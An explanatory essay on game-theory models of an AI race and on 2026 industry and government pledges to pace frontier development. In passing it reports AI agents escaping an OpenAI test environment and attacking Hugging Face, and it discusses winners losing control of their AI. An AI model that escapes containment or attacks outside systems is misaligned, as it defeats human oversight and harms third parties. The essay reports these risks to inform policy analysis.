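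Ash claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, the threshold is that high only if winning is at least as good as a disaster is bad. One reader of the post suggested that it might be, since winning could mean using vast resources for one's own values, and an individual leader might hope that superintelligence would save him from ageing and death.

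The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose to a rival, because the temptation to race alone depends on comparing a solo race with a joint pause, and A doesn't lose in either case. But the harm from losing does affect how much trust a pause requires. Suppose the payoff from pausing alone in the worked table is 0, so that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The game still stops being a prisoner's dilemma at p = 0.4, but the confidence that A needs at p = 0.45 rises from 18% to about 71%. Racing also remains the best reply to a rival who races, unless disaster is certain.

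### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a similar model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, an American policy research organisation. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and each has a 50% chance if they go at the same pace. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c.

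A country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. Its expected gain, G, is this increase multiplied by the difference between the payoffs for coming first and second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if G is greater than c, and an assurance game (which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game) if G is less than c. The title of their report mentions only one of these two results.

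The confidence that a country needs in its rival's restraint is G/c, because accelerating gains it G whatever the rival does but brings on the cost c only if the rival would otherwise have kept to the baseline. Suppose that coming first is worth 8 more than coming second and that x is 0.25, so G is 2. If c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, a country needs to be 67% confident, and if c is 10, only 20%.

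However large c is, accelerating remains the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because the rival has already imposed the full cost on both. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could relax. Relaxing it can change the result, as in the worked table, where a second racer adds to the danger. Game theory can't determine whether two reckless projects are much more dangerous than one, because that depends on the technology.

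In a longer version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in any given round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until it does. Mutual caution can then be an equilibrium even when G is greater than c, as long as these interim returns are sufficiently higher for a cautious country than for one that accelerates alone. The countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if either breaks an agreement. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this threat works if mutual caution earns more in the meantime than mutual acceleration. The threat also requires that each country can detect what the other is doing.

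Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from their model, which assumes that both countries have the same information and judge the risks and benefits in the same way.

### Four possible worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. The winner loses control 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% loosely on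 surveys of AI researchers.

Who wins also depends on the capability gap, Δ, which is the leader's head start, and on technological uncertainty, σ, which gives the trailing state a chance to win anyway. If the states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time.

Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, it pauses if its rival does. Above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races. For equally capable states, with B standing for 0.15/σ, the formulas are:

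- lower threshold: (W/0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × ½ − 1
- higher threshold: (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × ½ − 1

For unequal states, the ½ becomes the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds for equal states are about 1.59 and 8.86. These thresholds separate three of the four situations that Roussel and colleagues call worlds. If C is below 1.59, both states race ("Preemption"). Between 1.59 and 8.86, they are in an assurance game ("Trust"). Above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony").

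The fourth world, "Subversion", requires a capability gap. If Δ is 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. Once C is above about 1.35, the leader will pause whether or not its rival does. But the weaker state, which has little chance in a fair contest, will race against a pausing leader unless C is above about 3.56. Between these values, the leader pauses and the weaker state races. More trust wouldn't help here, since the weaker state would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause.

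A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.81 and 5.91. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. With σ at 0.2 and W back at 1, the thresholds are about 0.76 and 2.16.

In this model, one state still goes on to win when both pause, so equal states each lose half the time. A mutual pause is therefore closer to an agreement to build superintelligence carefully than to an agreement not to build it. That is why the winner's advantage affects the lower threshold here, while how bad it is to lose had no effect on the boundary in the forum post's model. A real moratorium that kept anyone from winning would remove more of the fear of losing.

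### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. They share two assumptions with advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand the stakes and care most about their own survival. They argue that three dangers follow from these assumptions.

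The most immediate risk is war. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. A state could avoid this risk only if it could hide an enormous project, if its rival didn't understand what superintelligence meant, or if its rival expected to win. In the last case, the race is close and neither side can count on victory.

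The winner could also lose control of its AI system. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would threaten its owner too, and it would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when control would be hardest. If the winner did keep control, the people in charge of the system would have so much power at home that liberal democracy would probably not survive.

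Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", which is another name for an assurance game.

This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both assumptions, but it doesn't quite establish the classification. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and in every model above, the type of game depends on that probability. If a disaster is unlikely enough, the temptation to race remains, however terrible the disaster would be. The threat to democracy may also matter less to the officials who decide whether to race than to citizens, because those officials could be among the people who gain power.

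### Would the winner really dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the prize itself. They accept that very advanced AI might allow a state to dominate rivals that have today's AI. It doesn't follow that each step forward allows it to dominate a rival one step behind. If domination requires a large lead, the leader has to build one and keep it, and they give several reasons to think that this would be hard:

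- Catching up may be easier than pushing forward. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, and a follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's.
- Rivals can steal models. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3.
- A rival that sees itself losing can sabotage or bomb a data centre.
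- Military strength may still depend on large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture.

One counterargument is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, could turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control of AI, and a state that had lost control of its AI would not dominate anyone. They don't claim that their arguments are conclusive, since better algorithms might let a leader pull away and security might improve.

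They make their case by changing the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in three steps. First, the dangers of a race lower the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1, but racing is still the best choice whatever the rival does. Second, doubts about domination lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. This equals the payoff for a joint pause, so a state whose rival pauses does equally well by racing or pausing. Only the third step produces an assurance game. It raises the payoff for a joint pause from 3 to 5 because states that cooperate could share safety research and reduce the risk of war.

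The numbers are meant only to show how the outcomes rank. A supporter of racing could object that the last step counts the benefits of successful cooperation as part of the payoff for not racing, even though whether rivals can cooperate is part of the dispute. But in one respect the revision understates the danger of racing, because it includes the risk of disaster only when both sides race, and a lone racer can cause a disaster too.

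A smaller prize weakens the case for racing, but also part of Katzke and Futerman's case against it, since a rival has less reason to attack a project that wouldn't let its owner dominate. The risk of war, however, depends on whether the rival believes the prize is large. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. They add that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

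Commentators also disagree about whether the rival is racing at all. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and many leading models were open for anyone to download. Rendall and colleagues still wrote in October 2026 that China didn't appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But Roussel and colleagues cite critics of a moratorium who point out that the head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

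Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no state's rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. If they are right, a state that races because it expects its rival to race may cause the race it feared. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

### What the players believe about the risk

All these models can produce a prisoner's dilemma, and the case for one is stronger than the forum post's title suggests. States act on the risk they perceive, so a government that thinks disaster very unlikely will see a prisoner's dilemma even if the true risk is high. In some models, so will a government that takes the risk seriously but thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as disaster. Someone who expects the rival to impose a permanent dictatorship could coherently hold this view. In Roussel and colleagues' model with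 W = 1, it means that C is close to 0, and two equally capable states will race.

Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year. This is good evidence of concern but much weaker evidence about C, because a person can worry about extinction and still think that losing to China would be about as bad. Most of the evidence about governments also dates from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), a plain-language summary by Roussel's group, calls it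 "a separate question" whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today.

According to the forum post, two heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while a third, Sam Altman of OpenAI, has said only that it is "not zero". In the post's model, a 10% chance makes the race an assurance game if a catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. At 1%, it would have to be more than 99 times as bad.

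*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper by an independent author, argues instead that defection is the dominant choice in AI development. Its main real-world evidence is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This shows how quickly a military race can escalate. But a drone doesn't threaten the side that launches it the way an uncontrolled AI would threaten its developer, so the example is weak evidence on whether a shared risk removes the temptation to race.

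A single sceptic about the risk can be enough to start a race. Suppose that A in the worked table puts the risk per racer at 0.45 and B puts it at 0.1. B races whatever A does. If A knows B's estimate, A races too, because at a risk of 0.45 A's payoff is 0.61 from a joint race and 0.55 from pausing alone. Now suppose that B agrees with A about the risk, but A is 90% sure that B is a sceptic. A then gives B at most a 10% chance of pausing, which is below the 18% A needs to justify pausing, so A races even if B was ready to pause.

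## What rivals know about each other's capabilities

A developer may know what its rival wants and how its rival judges the risk, but not how close the rival is to finishing. This uncertainty matters once developers choose how much safety to give up for speed, instead of only whether to race or pause. A developer that knows it is far ahead can be careful without expecting to lose the race. But in the best-known model of an AI race, telling all developers where they stand can make a disaster more likely.

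### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions don't affect the risk, because those teams never finish.

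A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins and succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, at e = 0.6 losing to a successful rival is 60% as bad as a disaster, and at e = 1 it is equally bad.

### When both teams can see the gap

Suppose there are two teams, both capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by taking fewer precautions, at a level below s − Δ. Its payoff would be just under s − Δ if it won and (1 − e)s if it let the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The laggard therefore does better by overtaking if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. The leader chooses Δ/e, the highest level at which the laggard has no reason to overtake it. If the gap is at least as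 large as the enmity, the leader can choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. The laggard could win only with safety just under 0.2, and it would get 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) by losing. If the leader tried 0.6, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.3, more than the 0.24 it would get by losing. With the leader's safety at 0.5, there is a 50% chance of disaster, even though the team that wins was ahead from the start. If the two teams are tied, safety falls to 0 and disaster is certain.

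Lower enmity makes the same gap safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a commitment by developers to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose that the winner gives away half, and that both teams consider money donated this way 20% as bad as a disaster. Losing then matters less, and the effective enmity falls from 0.6 to about 0.33. With a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81, and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.54. Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to withdraw from such a clause after learning each other's capabilities, but a winner powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings might not honour it.

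### How knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which every team knows everyone's. Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Cutting corners can add at most 1 to a team's score, so when μ is large, capability matters much more. The table applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 0.6.

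| μ | Disaster risk if nothing is known | If each team knows its own capability | If both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 2 | 0% | 21% | 27% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 14% |

In the top row, two teams that know nothing choose the same safety level, s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, and winning instead of losing is worth 0.6s to it. But half the time it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when 0.6s equals 0.5, so both teams choose a safety level of about 0.83.

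A team that knows its own capability chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1.6. A weak team expects to lose anyway, so extra risk matters little to it. A strong team takes more precautions, but even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.625, which is less than both teams choose when they know nothing about capabilities. Strong teams give up part of their advantage for safety, so scores are closer together than capabilities, ranging from 0 to 0.375 instead of from 0 to 1. Cutting safety by 0.01 now raises a team's chance of winning by about 2.7 percentage points, and this larger gain leads every team to take less care.

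Making both capabilities public can make the winner more or less likely to take risks, depending on μ. When μ is 1, the leader takes full precautions if capabilities are public and the gap is at least 0.6, which happens about 16% of the time. No team takes full precautions if it knows only its own capability. When μ is 4, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if that capability is below 1.6, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are below 1.6, which happens 16% of the time. With public capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever the gap is below 0.6, which happens 28% of the time. When μ is 8, the figures fall to 4% with private capabilities and about 14% with public ones, so the danger from close races shrinks more slowly than the danger from weak winners.

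The report's abstract states that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Its formulas support the narrower claim that total ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public capabilities. Public capabilities can be safer than private ones when μ and enmity are low enough.

### When luck can decide the race

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win by luck. Two states choose safety as before, and a state with score k beats one with score k′ with probability

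exp(mk) / (exp(mk) + exp(mk′)).

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the results match Armstrong's.

In this model, disclosing capabilities may show states that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case both cut safety steeply. Decisiveness (m) determines which effect is larger. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public capabilities are safer than private ones when m is below about 6 and riskier above that. The difference disappears at extreme decisiveness, where Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49% in both cases.

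A tie, the worst case for disclosure, shows why decisiveness matters so much. Each state weighs the extra chance of winning it gets by cutting safety against the extra risk if it wins. Under the model's payoffs, these balance when both choose a safety of 2/(me), or 1 if that is smaller. With an enmity (e) of 0.9, tied states take full precautions when m is 2, but choose a safety of 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.11 when m is 20. When m is low, luck matters so much that even states that know they are tied gain little from cutting safety. States that know only their own capabilities respond less to a fall in m, because the winner usually has a clearer lead and a little luck seldom changes the result.

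Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure helps early in a technology's development or in a new field, when progress is hard to predict, and that secrecy is safer near the end of development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a preprint that uses a different model, similarly reports that verifying research slows the race during development but makes its final stage less stable. If both are right, developers who adopt a disclosure rule early might have good reason to suspend it near the end, when outsiders most want to know what they have built.

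### Evidence from past races and an experiment

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 of these missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented this race.

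A mistaken belief about the missile gap seems to explain the first few years of the American build-up, but not most of it. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, and it had built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead. Producing more of an existing weapon also differs from inventing a dangerous new one, as Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves note.

The launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 is a better example of the harmful effect. It showed the United States that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, sped up the American programme, and a US satellite reached orbit four months later.

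Their example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results openly. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Funding grew rapidly, and the project went ahead with its first test although some physicists on it still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This sequence matches the model's prediction, but the war intensified over the same years, which would have raised both enmity and decisiveness.

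*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives more direct evidence on how people respond to their position in a race. Participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Unsafe choices were about as common when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%, and participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their unsafe choices.

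In exploratory analyses, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, with the odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest model. Participants who were behind also chose it more often than those who were ahead, but only after both players had made a safe move. This second result is less certain, because it was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

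In the race models, a competitor that learns it is far behind takes more precautions, because catching up isn't worth the risk. The participants who fell behind in the experiment seem to have taken fewer, perhaps because the gaps were small enough to close. If this finding holds, it is a problem for the case for disclosure. But the experiment had no group whose positions were hidden, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so it doesn't show what disclosure would do when a disaster would harm everyone.

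### More competitors

When capabilities are public, adding teams makes Armstrong's race more dangerous because it narrows the average gap between the top two, which is μ/(n + 1) for n teams. If μ is 1, the average gap is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. When capabilities are private, adding teams can make the race safer. If μ is 6 and enmity is 0.6, the risk is about 2.4% with two teams and 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

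Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, look at market structure instead of information. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

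That reasoning is weaker if the firm's own participation adds much of the danger, as in some of the models above. The critical number also affects what a government should do about resources such as computing power. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI. With few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they use some of the added resources for precautions, but above the critical number it makes AGI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore find that limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain can work better than restricting every firm's resources.

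### What the models take as common knowledge

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, capabilities are the only thing ever hidden from teams. Even when all capabilities are hidden, it is common knowledge how scores determine the winner, how likely each capability is, what every outcome is worth to every player, and exactly how the level of safety determines the chance of disaster.

Real developers know that finishing first is valuable and that precautions take time and money. They are less sure of capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build, which left them close to the model's no-information condition. Developers can now test their systems and compare published results, though rivals may hold better models that they haven't released. Test scores also measure what a system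 can do today rather than c, which determines who finishes first in the model.

Payoffs are harder to observe than capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany. They also find that when states differ in how much they mind a disaster, a cautious state becomes less safe if its rival is less cautious. A developer would not learn from published test results which kind of rival it has.

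The link between safety and disaster is the furthest from common knowledge. A team in the race model can choose a safety of 0.5, knowing this gives it a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. No developer can set its risk like that, and the heads of leading companies disagree about how large the risk is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent predicts that firms will release AI models even when they understand internally that great harm is probable. If so, a firm may know more about its own risk than its rivals do, which the race models don't allow for.

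Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that decisiveness may also be private knowledge, and this can undo the benefits of disclosure. Suppose states A and B know they are tied and have an enmity of 0.9. A believes m is 2, so it would take full precautions against a rival that agreed. But if A thinks B believes m is 6 and will therefore choose a safety level of 0.37, A's best reply is a safety level of only about 0.76. A cuts its precautions because of what it thinks B believes about the race, even though each knows exactly how capable the other is.

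## Public pledges to slow down and what they make common knowledge

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down, and more than a thousand of their employees signed a letter asking for the means to do it. In an assurance game, players mainly need confidence that the others will cooperate, and public statements like these might provide it, though they don't show rivals how close a company is to finishing.

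### Why publicity matters

In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) explains why the way people receive a message can matter as much as its content. Someone may want to join a protest only if enough others come to make arrests unlikely, so the call to protest has to be common knowledge, not just heard by each person.

In Chwe's main example, two coworkers (call them Ann and Ben) stand at opposite ends of a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to both to come for a drink, but each mainly wants to be with the other. If Ben can't see whether Ann heard, he stays on. He also stays on if he sees her look around for him but can't tell whether she spotted him, because she may then stay on, unsure that he heard.

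Chwe argues that ceremonies, rallies and broadcasts exist partly to remove such doubts. People who sit in a circle facing inwards can see that everyone else is paying attention. His evidence includes television advertising. Popular programmes charged more per viewer, and the firms most willing to pay sold products that people want more when others have them too. This fits the theory, though firms may have other reasons to pay extra for a large audience.

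*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* reports an experiment in which participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or with a partner for a potentially larger one, which they got only if the partner made the same choice. More of them tried to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs than when a messenger told both partners or when each learned them separately.

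However, the loudspeaker announced facts about the game, while a chief executive who says he wants to slow down is describing his own intentions. Everyone can hear him without believing him, so only the fact that he said it becomes common knowledge.

### Conditional pledges and assurance contracts

A developer that fears being the only one to stop can make a conditional pledge, which is a promise to stop if others do. An assurance contract combines such promises in an agreement that binds nobody until enough parties have signed.

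Suppose there are five developers. A, B and C will each pause if at least two others do, D will pause only if all the others do, and E won't pause at all. If they choose separately, A, B and C may all keep racing because none of them will pause first. Suppose someone then offers a contract that takes effect once three developers have signed. A can sign safely because it remains free to race if fewer than two others sign, and if two do, its condition for pausing is met. The same is true of B and C, so all three can sign and pause.

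If the contract took effect at two signatures, it could commit A alongside only B, but if it required all five, E's refusal would block it.

Without a penalty for breaking it, the contract changes only beliefs. That is enough to get A, B and C to pause, because each wants to pause once two others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, the contract would need a penalty large enough to make breaking it worse than keeping it.

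A pledge can also depend on a fact about the technology. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and begin a coordinated pause if a model fails.

### From Davos to the employees' letter

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that they would favour a pause if everyone paused. This made their preference public, but they risked little by stating it, because everyone is unlikely to pause and a single refusal would release the others. They did not reveal their companies' internal progress or what either man would do if most rivals, but not all, paused.

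In February, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The whole thing was a scam* that Anthropic had "walked back its core safety pledge".

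Anthropic's old promise to pause didn't depend on what rivals did. The new rule depends on Anthropic being ahead, so a rival that paused during a close race could not count on Anthropic to pause too. The change gave rivals less reason to expect a pause, although it may also have given them a more accurate idea of what Anthropic would have done anyway. It hardly affected the payoffs, except that Anthropic no longer risked the embarrassment of breaking the old promise.

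Felstead (2026) noted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that by June Anthropic was raising the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and two of his co-founders signed it.

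A signed letter is a good way to create common knowledge, because each signer can see who else has signed and knows that the others can see it too. Google and OpenAI employees gave this as their purpose in signing another open letter, on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their claim that the government's pressure on AI companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". In the July letter, this information was incomplete because some signers were anonymous. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, with 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones.

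The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers didn't ask for a stop or a pause. They acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes a need to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The letter changed only beliefs, but tools for verifying and enforcing a slowdown could change the payoffs.

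OpenAI helped word the open letter and endorsed it, but also left the timing open. In the statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said only that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", so a rival couldn't tell how much risk it would accept before that point.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Earlier in July, about 1,200 AI agents had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited this incident, along with the growing use of AI to build better AI, as his reasons for wanting to slow down. The essay appeared on 12 September and set out three steps:

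- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other two depend on other parties.

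*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the plan within hours. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In the race models, a developer that keeps improving its systems without releasing them is still racing.

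The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* that blunt statements create common knowledge and euphemisms don't. "Pacing" is vaguer than "pausing", and Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Chwe adds that people need shared symbols, so that each knows how the others understand a message. After 12 September, everyone could know that the heads of four companies had endorsed pacing, but not whether all four meant slower research, later releases or more testing.

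They also could not see how willing each man was to act. Altman publicly supported Amodei in a dispute with the US government earlier in the year, but according to Marcus, who cites the New York Times, he had already been secretly negotiating a deal to take over Anthropic's business. A rival who believes this will discount Altman's praise for pacing, however many people heard it.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first large stage of building it) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes the announcement and treats his campaign as self-interested. A company that wanted only to look cautious would be less willing to lose six weeks, though outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway.

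Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be safe. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and guessed that Amodei would not. That guess is hard to reconcile with what Amodei said at Davos. A rival that had followed his statements all year still couldn't be sure whether he preferred a joint pause to a joint race, and without knowing that, it couldn't tell which game it was in.

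### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Of the year's events, this was the closest to Chwe's public rituals, because rivals committed themselves at the same moment and in front of one another. They committed to checks but not to a slower pace. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it changed the payoffs only as far as a company would mind being caught breaking its word.

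Four days earlier, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Through the channel, each government could learn things the other would otherwise keep private, and news of a serious accident might raise both governments' estimates of the risk. But the channel doesn't reward either country for slowing down or reveal how advanced secret projects are.

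### Objections from Meta, Trump and China

World Journal's *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, a Chinese-language commentary from September, lists those who rejected Amodei's proposal. Trump insisted that slowing down would hand America's lead to China. Chinese officials called the idea a delaying tactic by American AI giants. Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry's chips, and Meta, which the commentary places outside the top three developers, also objected.

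According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His example suggests that a company may hold back a product without assurances from its rivals. It is weaker evidence that a company would unilaterally slow its research, where the fear of falling behind is greatest.

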